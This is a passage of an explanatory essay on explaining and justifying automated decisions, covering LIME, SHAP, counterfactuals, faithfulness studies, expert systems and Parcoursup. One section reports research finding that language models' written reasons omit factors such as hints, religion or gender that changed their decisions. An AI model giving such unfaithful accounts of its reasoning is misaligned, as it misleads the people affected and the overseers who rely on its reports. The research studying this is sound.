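People usually ask narrow questions when they want a decision explained. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) describes everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social. They are contrastive because people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. If a claimant asks why an agency stopped her payment and not her neighbour's, the answer is some difference between their records. If she asks why it stopped the payment instead of phoning her, the answer is in the agency's policy, not her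 record. Explanations are selective because people expect to hear only the significant causes, and social because one person gives them to another.

An explanation can therefore suit one audience and be useless to another. An engineer looking for a fault may need the model's internal weights, while the claimant probably wants to hear about the £900 that arrived in her bank account in March. Zerilli and colleagues think that technical detail can make an explanation worse, and they cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation, which are roughly to say only what you believe, what is necessary and what is relevant. A short explanation can follow these maxims and leave out a great deal while still being true, but it is false if it names a cause that made no difference to the decision.

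### What explainable AI provides

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable. Its methods mostly explain outputs, such as the claimant's score, in quite different ways.

The simplest way to explain an automated decision is to make it with an *interpretable model*, one that people can read. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan score calculated as 0.5 times the applicant's recent defaults, minus 0.2 times income, minus 0.3 times credit history. The same formula applies to every applicant, and anyone can work out a score by hand. Because the model itself serves as the explanation, the explanation cannot misdescribe it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, welcome such models where developers can build them, but point out that it is hard to find a simple model that performs well on text or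 images.

When a model is too complicated to read, developers can explain its outputs after the fact. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the claimant's record and runs each through the model. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the resulting scores. This *surrogate model* imitates the complicated model for records close to hers. Babic and colleagues compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. If a bank refuses Steve a loan, the line that fits his case will not fit Stacey's, and they conclude that LIME merely rationalises the bank's decision. This seems too harsh if the bank only tells Steve how small changes to his record would affect his score, since a curve does have a slope at each point. But if the bank presents the line as the rule it applied to him, the criticism is fair, because the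 model contains no such rule.

*Feature attribution* divides a score among the inputs. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, the average loan applicant scores 0.4. One applicant's low income adds 0.2, his two recent defaults add 0.3 and his stable job subtracts 0.1, which brings him to 0.8. These contributions are SHAP values, calculated by hand in the next part of this section. Averaging their sizes, without the signs, over many applicants gives a global explanation of which inputs affect the model's scores most.

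A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the record that would have led to a different result. The agency might tell the claimant that the system would not have flagged her if the deposit had been below £200. There are usually many such changes, and some, like being ten years older, are no use to her. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites a deeper objection from Kasirzadeh and Smart, who argue that counterfactuals can presuppose an incoherent picture of society. It is hard to say, for instance, what else in a woman's record would have been different if she had belonged to another ethnic group.

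Finally, a *language model* that screens claims can write out reasons for its output that may look very similar to an official's. But it produces them in much the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match what determined the output.

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Interpretable model | What formula or set of rules turns any claimant's record into a score? |
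| Surrogate model (LIME) | Which small changes to this record would move its score most? |
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | How much of the difference between this score and the average goes to each input? |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change to this record would have kept the score below the threshold? |
| Reasons from a language model | What grounds does the model produce for its output? |

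The adviser cannot use any of these methods to find out what happened between the flag and the letter. She needs to know whether an official opened the file, what he read there and why he stopped the payment.

### A Shapley value by hand

SHAP divides the score among the inputs. It is based on a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

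Suppose the fraud score depends on two inputs: A, a large undeclared deposit, and B, a recent change of address. The score is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both. The claimant has both. We can find how much each input contributes by adding them one at a time, in each possible order, and noting how much each one raises the score.

| Order | Rise from A | Rise from B |
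|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| B first, then A | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A is credited with 0.4 and B with 0.3, which together with the starting value of 0.1 add up to her score of 0.8. For any number of inputs, an input's Shapley value is the average rise it produces in the score over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion orders, so SHAP usually approximates the values.

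By itself, the deposit adds only 0.2 to the claimant's score, and the change of address only 0.1. The other 0.4 appears only when the two occur together, and Shapley's method splits it equally between them. The claimant might therefore wrongly conclude that the deposit was responsible for half of her score. If the deposit came from selling her furniture when she moved house, her innocent explanation is about the combination, but she can't tell from the two numbers how much the combination added.

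She also can't tell from the credits whether contesting the deposit would restore her payment. In this model it would, since her score without the deposit is 0.2. A different model could give 0.75 for A alone and 0.65 for B alone, but still 0.1 for neither and 0.8 for both. The rises for A would then be 0.65 and 0.15, and those for B 0.55 and 0.05, so the credits would again be 0.4 and 0.3. But removing either input alone would leave her above the threshold of 0.6, so she would have to disprove both.

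The credits also depend on which records are used for comparison. To calculate a score "without" an input, the software has to replace it, typically with values from other people's records. If the agency compared the claimant only with people who had also just moved, her change of address would get no credit and the deposit would get 0.6, even though the model and her record were the same.

Finally, the numbers don't show whether the deposit was wages, whether moving house is evidence of fraud, or why the agency stops payments at 0.6. Lima and colleagues worry that explanations after the fact give decision subjects a false sense of understanding and control. For example, a claimant might spend a month disputing the deposit when the model would have flagged her anyway.

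### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the output, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing to its audience. If a claimant's fraud score rose mainly because of her postcode, she may find that explanation absurd and readily accept one that cites undeclared income instead. A reader can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is plausible, but must experiment on the system to find out whether it is faithful.

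One kind of experiment changes the inputs to see whether the output responds as the explanation implies. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses such a measure, which runs from 1, when the attributions fully agree with the model's behaviour, to −1, when the inputs they rank as important matter least. Another gives the explanation to an observer and tests whether it helps her predict what the system will do with similar cases. Neither is a direct test of the process inside the model, so a good result supports the explanation's faithfulness but does not prove it.

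### Do attributions match the model?

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict Californian house prices from 8 inputs and red wine quality from 11. They trained 85 models for each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then changed one input at a time by a fixed amount.

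If an attribution is faithful, changing the input with the most credit should change the prediction more than changing the input with the least. On the housing data, SHAP and LIME each failed this easy test in 6% of cases. On the wine data, where the inputs are correlated, SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%. Both did worse on finer distinctions. Between 26% and 33% of the inputs with almost no credit still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation. In 33% to 70% of cases, the sizes of the top two credits were out of proportion to the effects of those inputs.

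Some of these failures may come from the test. In the second fraud model above, removing the deposit lowers the score three times as much as removing the change of address, although their credits are 0.4 and 0.3. The Shapley values are correct, but they average over several comparisons, while the test makes only one. Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method is at fault. Even so, the credits can mislead the claimant, who is likely to read them as the effects of changing her record.

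The evidence is weaker still when SHAP is applied to the inside of a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from a model. The experiment strengthened or weakened features and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. The correlation for how much a feature mattered was about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. There was no statistically significant correlation for whether a feature pushed the output up or down. If an explanation got the direction wrong, the claimant would be told that something counted against her when it had counted in her favour.

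### Do written reasons match the model?

Early experiments on language models planted a cue in the question, such as a hint that a particular answer was correct. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that these hints changed many answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied it to newer reasoning models in 2025. The method is less informative about more capable models because planted cues change their answers less often.

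Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked instead for influences already present in ordinary applications. They gave seven language models, all from 2025, three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. Another language model read a few of the applications and suggested characteristics that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style. The researchers then produced pairs of applications that differed, as far as possible, in only one characteristic, and compared the decisions. They counted a characteristic as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

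Every model had hidden influences of this kind. In the hiring task, which used 1,336 applications, five of the seven models favoured female candidates. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications. Where religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited it only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem for one version of the applicant, but said good credit outweighed it for the other. Each explanation is plausible alone, so an applicant who received only one could not notice the inconsistency.

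The researchers tested their method by secretly instructing one model to favour certain characteristics, and the method detected 85% of these planted biases. But changing a name can change more than one characteristic, and the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested characteristics because the pairs did not isolate them well enough. The method is also lenient about what counts as citing an influence. Reasoning that calls an applicant's ethnicity irrelevant counts as citing it, even if ethnicity affected the decision. The effects were fairly small, typically a few percentage points. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks had found effects of 6% to 12% on the same hiring data, and part of the difference may be that models show less bias when they reason in writing first.

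Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar cases. Eighteen models were given cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw a case and a model's answer to it, then predicted that model's answer to a second case that differed in at most two respects. The observers made this prediction both without and with the model's explanation, for 7,000 pairs of cases.

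The measure of faithfulness was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation would have eliminated 30% of their errors (0.06 / 0.20). The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5% on this measure. The average was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

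Some explanations also misled the observers. All five observers made the wrong prediction for between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

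These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. A model's reasons can help an observer predict most of its decisions while omitting a characteristic that changes three or four in every hundred. An agency choosing a system may reasonably care about how well its explanations predict decisions on average, but a claimant has only one explanation and can't tell from the average whether it is misleading.

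Researchers also disagree about whether a language model has any special access to its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that it probably does not, because the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without information about that process, and that existing tests of faithfulness are not suited to such explanations. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer, and found that the model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This suggests some special access, but the other model's explanation provided most of the benefit. An observer may learn a good deal from any sensible account of why someone would give that answer.

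### Several explanations of one decision

Different methods can explain the same score differently and all be right. In the original fraud model, the deposit raises the score by 0.2 for someone who hasn't moved house and by 0.6 for someone who has, and its Shapley value is 0.4. Each figure is the correct answer to a different question about how much the deposit mattered, so it is pointless to argue over which is the deposit's real contribution without specifying the question.

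Equally accurate models can also differ in what they rely on, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Suppose most fraudsters in the agency's records have both an undeclared deposit and a second phone number. One model may rely on the deposits and another on the phone numbers. Both could have the same error rate and flag the same claimant, but their decisions would need different explanations.

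In their own experiment, Spieker and colleagues found that comparably accurate models seldom disagreed about which input was most important. Under SHAP, two such models disagreed in 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. Under LIME, they disagreed in 3% and less than 1%. Even when SHAP showed a disagreement, the models' behaviour usually did not confirm it. In 76% of these cases for houses and 66% for wine, at least one model was not more sensitive to the input SHAP had ranked first for it. Some apparent differences between models may therefore come from the explanation method. But the datasets were small and the 16 housing models were all of one type, so larger systems may differ more. The researchers also can't say whether LIME's near-total agreement is genuine or LIME hides real differences.

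So "the explanation" of a decision is usually one of several, and they are not all equally good. An account of a model the agency didn't use, however accurate, does not explain how the claimant got her score. But the existence of that other model does raise the question of why the agency chose one that flags her for her deposit when an equally accurate one might not have flagged her. To avoid confusion, an agency should state which model it is explaining, by which method, and in comparison with whom. This would also make it harder to select whichever explanation looks best. People who control a system can produce misleading explanations of it, and a reader often can't detect this from the explanation alone.

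### Whether computers should meet a higher standard than people

An official's decision to stop a payment is also hard to explain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. Officials can readily give reasons, but these may not be why they acted, because people are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues also quote a researcher who claims that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. The checker would be unlikely to give the applicant's appearance as his reason, yet nobody demands an account of what went on in his brain.

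Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but dispute what form it should take. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels of explanation. The physical level concerns what a thing is made of, the design level how its parts work together, and the intentional level what it believes and wants. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, knowing that she is saving for a house is enough to explain why. Since people explain their own decisions at the intentional level, Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should take a similar form. They criticise a House of Lords committee that was prepared to delay the use of deep neural networks until someone could explain their decisions thoroughly, a standard that human decision-makers don't meet.

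Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human deciders. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that the systems should be more transparent. The second premise looks doubtful. If two hospitals are equally dirty, a patient who complains about one of them is not mistaken. Evidence that officials invent their reasons may be a good argument for checking officials more closely.

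Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard directly. They begin with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. At the intentional level, one could say that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply. But this leaves out what investigators most needed to know, that the design allowed one faulty sensor to cause a disaster. Similarly, the families in HMRC's campaign needed to hear about the unused bookings, not that the system "believed" they had emigrated.

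Explanations at the design level matter for people as well. When a neurological disorder makes someone swear uncontrollably, the explanation is the disorder, not a desire to insult anybody. But researchers know far less about how a brain produces decisions than engineers can find out about most algorithms. Engineers can also change algorithms much more easily than brains can be changed, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think people bear more responsibility for what algorithms do. In a footnote, they mention that a double standard might also be justified because people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive scrutiny.

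Their other argument is that some systems have no explanation at the intentional level. Dennett allows talk of a system's beliefs only where it helps to predict what the system will do. A neural network that recognises dogs might combine the values of 1,200 pixels into quantities that correspond to no ordinary concept. Nobody can say what the network would have to "believe" about a dog, so nobody can use such beliefs to predict its output. An approximate explanation in familiar words may not reflect how the network works, and there may be no way to check whether it does.

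This argument is stronger for images than for benefit claims, where the inputs already have names such as "deposit" and "address". For language models, the experiment by Mayne and colleagues comes close to Dennett's test, since it measures whether stated reasons help observers predict behaviour. The reasons do help, but they leave most of the observers' errors uncorrected. Explanations in terms of reasons therefore seem partly available for these systems, which is less than Zerilli and colleagues need but more than Günther and Kasirzadeh's example suggests.

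Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues into why people ask more of computers than of other people. The researchers think that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. If so, the demand for transparency rests partly on an illusion, though it could still be reasonable. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, gives a more practical reason for public administration to explain AI-supported decisions by the same standard as human ones. If an agency has to explain such a decision in ordinary language, as it would any other, it remains fully responsible for the decision and cannot use the mathematics as an excuse.

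Asking who needs the explanation can settle much of this dispute. The claimant needs an answer in ordinary language, and Zerilli and colleagues are right that a description of the model's layers would be no substitute. But someone has to check that the answer is true, and that person needs access to the system. An agency can run the claimant's record again without the deposit and see whether the flag disappears. An official's reasons are much harder to test, because he can't forget the claimant's file and decide again without the deposit. It would be odd to refuse to test the computer because the official can't be tested in the same way.

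## Explanation and justification compared

Suppose removing the £900 deposit does make the flag disappear. The claimant's adviser then has a faithful explanation of at least part of why the flag appeared, but she still does not know whether such a deposit is a good reason to stop anyone's payment. Computer scientists found this gap between explanation and justification more than forty years ago, in programs simple enough to read.

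### A program that could recite its rules

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an expert system that researchers at MIT had built to help doctors choose doses of the heart drug digitalis. Expert systems apply specialists' rules to individual cases. Digitalis strengthens the heartbeat, but the dose that helps is close to the dose that poisons, and some patients are more sensitive than others. The doctor entered data about the patient, and the program lowered the dose if it found something that increases sensitivity. It could also describe in English the steps it had carried out.

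In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. He answered them himself, recorded the sessions and later read the transcripts without formally analysing them. Some questions were about method, such as how the program had calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body. Others came from confusion about wording, as when one user was unsure whether a patient's kidney function counted as "stable" if it was abnormal but not changing. Users also asked for justifications. One who read that the dose should be reduced for a while wanted to know why, and Swartout told him that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

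A program that can translate its code into English can answer the question about method. It can't answer the question about surgery unless it also contains the medical knowledge behind the rule, and most expert systems didn't, because they worked without it. Swartout compares them to a cook who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In another paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he adds that programmers need the knowledge behind the rules only while they are writing the program, so it never gets into the code.

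His solution was to have a second program write the medical one. The second program drew on facts, for example that digitalis and a high level of calcium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, and on principles for applying them. It recorded its reasoning as it worked from general goals to detailed steps, and XPLAIN could use that record to tell a doctor why a step was medically sensible.

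These justifications gave the actual reasons the rule was in the program, so they were faithful, and if the medicine was sound, they were also good. A machine learning model has no comparable record for its weights, because nobody arrived at them by reasoning. People did choose what the model should predict, which data it should learn from and the score at which the agency should act, and they could write down their reasons for those choices at the time. But anyone justifying a particular output will usually have to work out the reasons afterwards.

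### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues think that reasons worked out afterwards can be good enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An effective explanation of a decision must supply the decider's motivating reason.
2. Methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot supply it for a black-box model, because they only fit a simpler model to the output afterwards.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons, and people can find those by moral reasoning without knowing how the model works.
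4. Trust does not require understanding, and understanding does not guarantee trust.
5. So people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

Paracetamol is their example of trust without understanding. Researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain, but people have taken it for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. For understanding without trust, they imagine a simple and transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs accepted medical factors properly but also reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less.

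The first premise seems too strong. The faulty sensor helped explain the Lion Air crash without anyone attributing a motive to the aircraft. If an explanation needs only true causes, the second premise shows that some methods are bad at finding them, not that black-box models cannot be explained.

The sports car example also suggests a use for transparency. Patients would be right to distrust the algorithm, but they can find out about the car's role only if someone examines how the algorithm works or tests it with different cars. If the rule were hidden in a black box, they might go on trusting the algorithm. The example shows that a transparent system can be a bad one, which is a reason to want to see how a system works.

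Paracetamol is a better example for their purposes, but it differs from a fraud flag in two ways. Trials can measure whether a drug relieves pain, but an agency can't measure whether its flags are accurate by counting every stopped payment as a detected fraud. A patient can also take paracetamol because it helps most people and stop if it doesn't help her, whereas a claimant can't opt out of a flag that is wrong about her, even if it is right about most people.

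Babic and colleagues also compare justification to an appeal. An American appeals court usually examines whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. It does not investigate whether, as a former prosecutor, she was too sympathetic to the police. They concede that a bribe would be relevant, so the court does not ignore motives entirely. The comparison is also imperfect because the trial judge wrote her opinion when she decided the case, and courts often refuse to accept reasons that a public body thought of later.

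Babic and colleagues' longest example is a queue for kidneys. Fifty Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, are waiting with fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health. The algorithm puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, but suggest that if a random process produced it, someone might defend it as procedurally neutral. They think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate kidneys, though it might be right for scarce vaccines in an emergency. They leave open whether a justification should concern the process, the outcome or both.

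If the process can matter, Tom needs to know what it was. A lottery and a racist rule could produce the same queue, and only the lottery has a neutral procedure to appeal to. (A fair lottery would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws, so the queue itself is excellent evidence that there wasn't one.)

The same problem arises in their example of a flu outbreak, in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. This may be acceptable if the white patients are sicker, but not if doctors are failing to recognise illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, the hospital has to explain the disparity. Babic and colleagues are right that Tom could do without a list of SHAP values, but their own examples require other kinds of explanation.

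### Whether good reasons make transparency unnecessary

Some philosophers go further and argue that people want transparency because it supports fair procedures, lets them plan and challenge decisions, and builds trust. They argue that justifications do all of this at least as well. If so, there is no reason to look inside a model that can provide good justifications.

They imagine two models. The first is a black box that recommends a decision. The second, trained on moral philosophy and the relevant subject, writes an argument for the recommendation, which need not match how the first model reached it. A person then reads the argument and decides.

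Suppose a doctor, Susan, is advising Dave, who has late-stage cancer and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy the food of his community. She is inclined to recommend chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years but would cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. The first model recommends palliative care, partly because Dave's ethnic group correlates with things that matter in his case. A faithful explanation of that recommendation would mention his ethnicity, which might lead him to reject good advice. The second model's argument would mention the food, which Susan had overlooked even though she had entered his background in her notes.

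One objection to requiring justification is that only reliability matters. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. When they disagree, it seems sensible to follow A, whatever reasons B gives. Defenders of justification reply that the choice depends on B's reasons, which may show that the case is among the 1% that A gets wrong. When B is wrong, its argument will probably contain an invented fact or a bad inference that the user can notice.

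Following B when its argument is convincing would help only if the user were rarely convinced when B was wrong. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the two systems make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases they would disagree about 206 times, and A would be right in 198 of those. Suppose also that an official finds B's argument convincing in 90% of the cases where B is right and A is wrong, and in 20% of the cases where A is right and B is wrong. He would be convinced about 47 times, and B would be right in only 7 of them. For B to be the better choice when its argument convinces him, that 20% would have to fall below 4%.

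He may manage that if B's reasons are easy to check. If B points to payslips from an undeclared job, he can look at them and will seldom be wrong about whether they exist. But if B gives a fluent argument about why people in the claimant's position tend to conceal income, he may well be misled more than one time in twenty-five.

The defenders accept that people often fall for bad arguments, but reply that whether an argument is sound is a separate question from whether people can tell. That is true but doesn't help the official decide what to do. They also say that an agency can insist on reliability as well as reasons, which is good advice but concedes that reasons can't replace reliability. Finally, they argue that people are even worse at constructing sound justifications than at finding faults in other people's, which is why researchers review one another's work. This may show that the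 official does better with B than on his own, but in this example he could follow A.

Some unfair decisions also come with arguments that contain no mistake. In another of the defenders' examples, a bank's system rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, on the ground that his score is below 720. It typically rejects similar white applicants only if their scores are below about 660. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees only Sam's file will find nothing wrong with the argument.

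The defenders answer that transparency would not reliably expose this either. In a society with a history of racial injustice, even a model that estimates everyone's risk without bias may use race, or something correlated with it, so finding race among the inputs would not settle whether the procedure was unfair. They would instead check regularly whether the bank's justifications are consistent across applicants. Such a check could well catch the problem, but it would do so by revealing that the bank did not apply the 720 standard to everyone, which is a fact about how its decisions came about. Sam needs this fact, even though he does not need the model's weights.

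They also argue that a biased model need not make the procedure unfair if the banker applies a single standard and rejects recommendations that depart from it. This may be right where a person actually decides, but it does not apply to a claimant whose payment stops automatically when her score crosses the threshold.

The arguments about planning and challenge have similar limits. Sam can't plan around a rule that penalises him for being Black, so a bank that held itself to a reasonable standard would serve him better than one that only disclosed the rule. But if the bank disclosed it, he could at least go to a different bank or a lawyer. And although a good decision is still good if the model reached it in an odd way, someone who suspects that a decision about her is bad may need to know how the model reached it to find the error.

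Baum, Schmidt and colleagues raise a further objection about knowledge. If an official doesn't know how the system reached its output, his belief that a claimant hid a job may be true and justified but still fail the safety condition for knowledge. A second model that writes arguments does not remove the problem, because it would have written them for whatever the first model recommended.

The defenders reply that knowing how an output arose seldom shows whether it is right. Even reliable models mostly use proxies, and a list of proxies is not much use to someone who doesn't know what they stand for. Both sides seem partly right. If the official confirms the job with the claimant's employer, his belief rests on the employer's answer and no longer depends on how the flag arose. But if he only reads a persuasive argument, he still depends on a system he doesn't understand.

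### A known mechanism with the wrong target

Knowing how an algorithm works can reveal little about whether its decisions are justified. In a 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that helped allocate resources to patients in a healthcare system. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a proxy for medical need. The cost predictions were accurate, but Black patients were much sicker than white patients at the same level of spending, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed.

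Someone could have checked every step from a patient's record to the predicted cost without finding a mistake, because the mistake was treating cost as a measure of need. Checking the calculation also cannot establish that need was the right thing to measure. If the healthcare system should have sent resources where they would do the most good, and if spending happened to correspond to that benefit, the same predictions might have been defensible. People have to argue about what the resources are for in order to decide between need and benefit.

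Explanations still mattered in this case. The researchers could trace the disparity to its source because they knew that the algorithm predicted cost. If the healthcare system had kept this secret and issued a well-written statement about putting the sickest patients first, the statement would have concealed the problem. Patients needed to know what the algorithm predicted, which is much simpler to explain than how it made the prediction.

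Gillis and Simons (2019) argue in *Explanation < Justification* that accountability requires justification and justification requires explanation, but that the kind of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and finds an investigator's report by her bed. It describes the forces on the wheel and the molecular structure of the car's bodywork. The report may be true, but she wants Ford to justify itself, because the wheel came off a car it had serviced the month before. Ford could hardly do that without explaining what its mechanics had done, but it would not need to describe the bodywork's molecular structure.

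Their other example is a hypothetical tool that lets Facebook users change details about themselves and see how their News Feed changes. A user might learn that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats. He might then feel that Facebook had explained itself, but he still wouldn't know why the company ranks posts by engagement. Gillis and Simons think that technical explanations can suit powerful companies by distracting people from such choices. They want institutions to justify their choices mainly to regulators with the power to act, rather than to isolated individuals. That makes sense for the agency's threshold of 0.6, but less so for the claimant's deposit, since a regulator is unlikely to know that she sold her furniture.

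### Reasons that the recipient can accept

A justification can be sound even if nobody finds it convincing. Some researchers think it should also give the affected person reasons she can accept.

Tajouri and colleagues begin with a distinction they attribute to Henin and Le Métayer. An explanation is descriptive and intrinsic, since it conveys knowledge about the system. A justification is normative and extrinsic, since it judges the outcome by a standard outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of his income. The bank might justify the refusal by citing a regulation intended to stop people from borrowing more than they can repay.

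Tajouri and colleagues agree that the two differ, but they don't think that a justification must refer to an external norm. They emphasise instead that it seeks the recipient's agreement through argument, an idea they take from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman. From the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on rational action they derive four models, each of which can serve either to explain or to justify:

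| Model | Used to explain | Used to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Describes correctly how the system works | Argues that the system meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | Reports which norms shaped the design | Argues that the result complies with a norm, even one that played no part in the design |
| Expressive | Reports the designers' actual motives and values | Appeals to values that the recipient shares |
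| Communicative | Exchanges arguments until the recipient understands the system | Exchanges arguments so that the recipient can accept the decision as legitimate |

They apply these models to university admissions in France. Since 2018, a national platform called Parcoursup has matched school-leavers with first-year places. Its predecessor often used lotteries for oversubscribed subjects, which France's highest administrative court noted had no legal basis. Parcoursup uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a 1962 method for producing a stable match, in which no student and course would both prefer each other to what they have. But the universities set the academic criteria, which can vary even between departments. Some select by hand and others use local algorithms. Anyone can look up how the matching works, but an applicant may not be able to find out why a department ranked her below someone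 else.

Regional education authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. One department can receive another 500 to 1,000 requests directly, and universities often reply with standard letters. In a 2023 poll, 83% of respondents found Parcoursup stressful, and in a 2019 survey 27% of students called it unfair.

Tajouri and colleagues find that the authorities' answers fail under all four models:

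- The technical help concerns the platform, but applicants want advice about which courses to apply for.
- The authorities insist that the system is legal, but rejected applicants believe that good students deserve the course of their choice.
- The authorities value efficient matching, but families complain that the process is dehumanising.
- Applicants want to argue their case with someone from the course, and they rarely get the chance.

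This is good evidence that applicants do not get the answers they want. It is weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, more dialogue, because Tajouri and colleagues did not test whether dialogue would convince anyone. Popular courses have more good applicants than places, and dialogue would not change that. Departments that receive hundreds of requests in a short time may also be unable to hold these conversations, as Tajouri and colleagues recognise.

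One of their examples shows a different problem, in which the official justification hides the true reason. According to a book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, the rules forbid selecting master's students by their grades, but the director of a law programme admitted that selection was in practice based on grades. The admissions platform for master's courses then recorded rejected applicants as "satisfactory" and successful ones as "excellent", and that rating served as the official justification. These applicants needed to know the true reason, and a more persuasive conversation about the false one would not have helped them.

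Tajouri and colleagues call a justification strategic if it replaces the true reasons with ones the recipient will accept. They imagine a company that rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and claims to do so to support the local economy. An applicant might accept this after careful thought even if the company is really using addresses to exclude poorer people or ethnic minorities. The recipient's agreement therefore means little unless she also has a faithful explanation to check the reasons against.

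Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people should receive both an explanation and a justification. In their view, justifications give people the information they most want, help them decide whether to accept or contest a decision, and encourage everyone involved in a system to think about accountability. They recommend that a justification state the norms behind the system, present several points of view, invite disagreement and suit the relationship between the institution and the person.

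Kolářová and Schmude illustrate this with a system that Austria's public employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sample sheet gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification can harm people. Another lists the ethical principles the service claimed to have followed. They suggest adding a sheet on whether the system lives up to those principles. That sheet seems essential, because without it jobseekers would have to rely on the service's own claim.

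Their position paper argues for justifications but does not test them on jobseekers. It describes a 2019 project in which Lee and colleagues worked with the people affected to design a system for distributing donated food. Participants could choose which values the system should prioritise, such as access to food, income or travel time. They became more willing to accept decisions, even those that sent a donation elsewhere. But they had both influenced the system and learned its reasons, and their influence may explain why they became more accepting.

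Willingness to accept decisions is an incomplete measure of success. Babic and colleagues warn that institutions can use justifications to placate people and suppress criticism. A letter that persuaded an honest claimant to accept a wrongly stopped payment would be worse than no letter. A better experiment would include both correct and incorrect decisions, give some people only an explanation and others a justification as well, and measure which group was better at contesting the incorrect decisions.

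## The reasons the law requires

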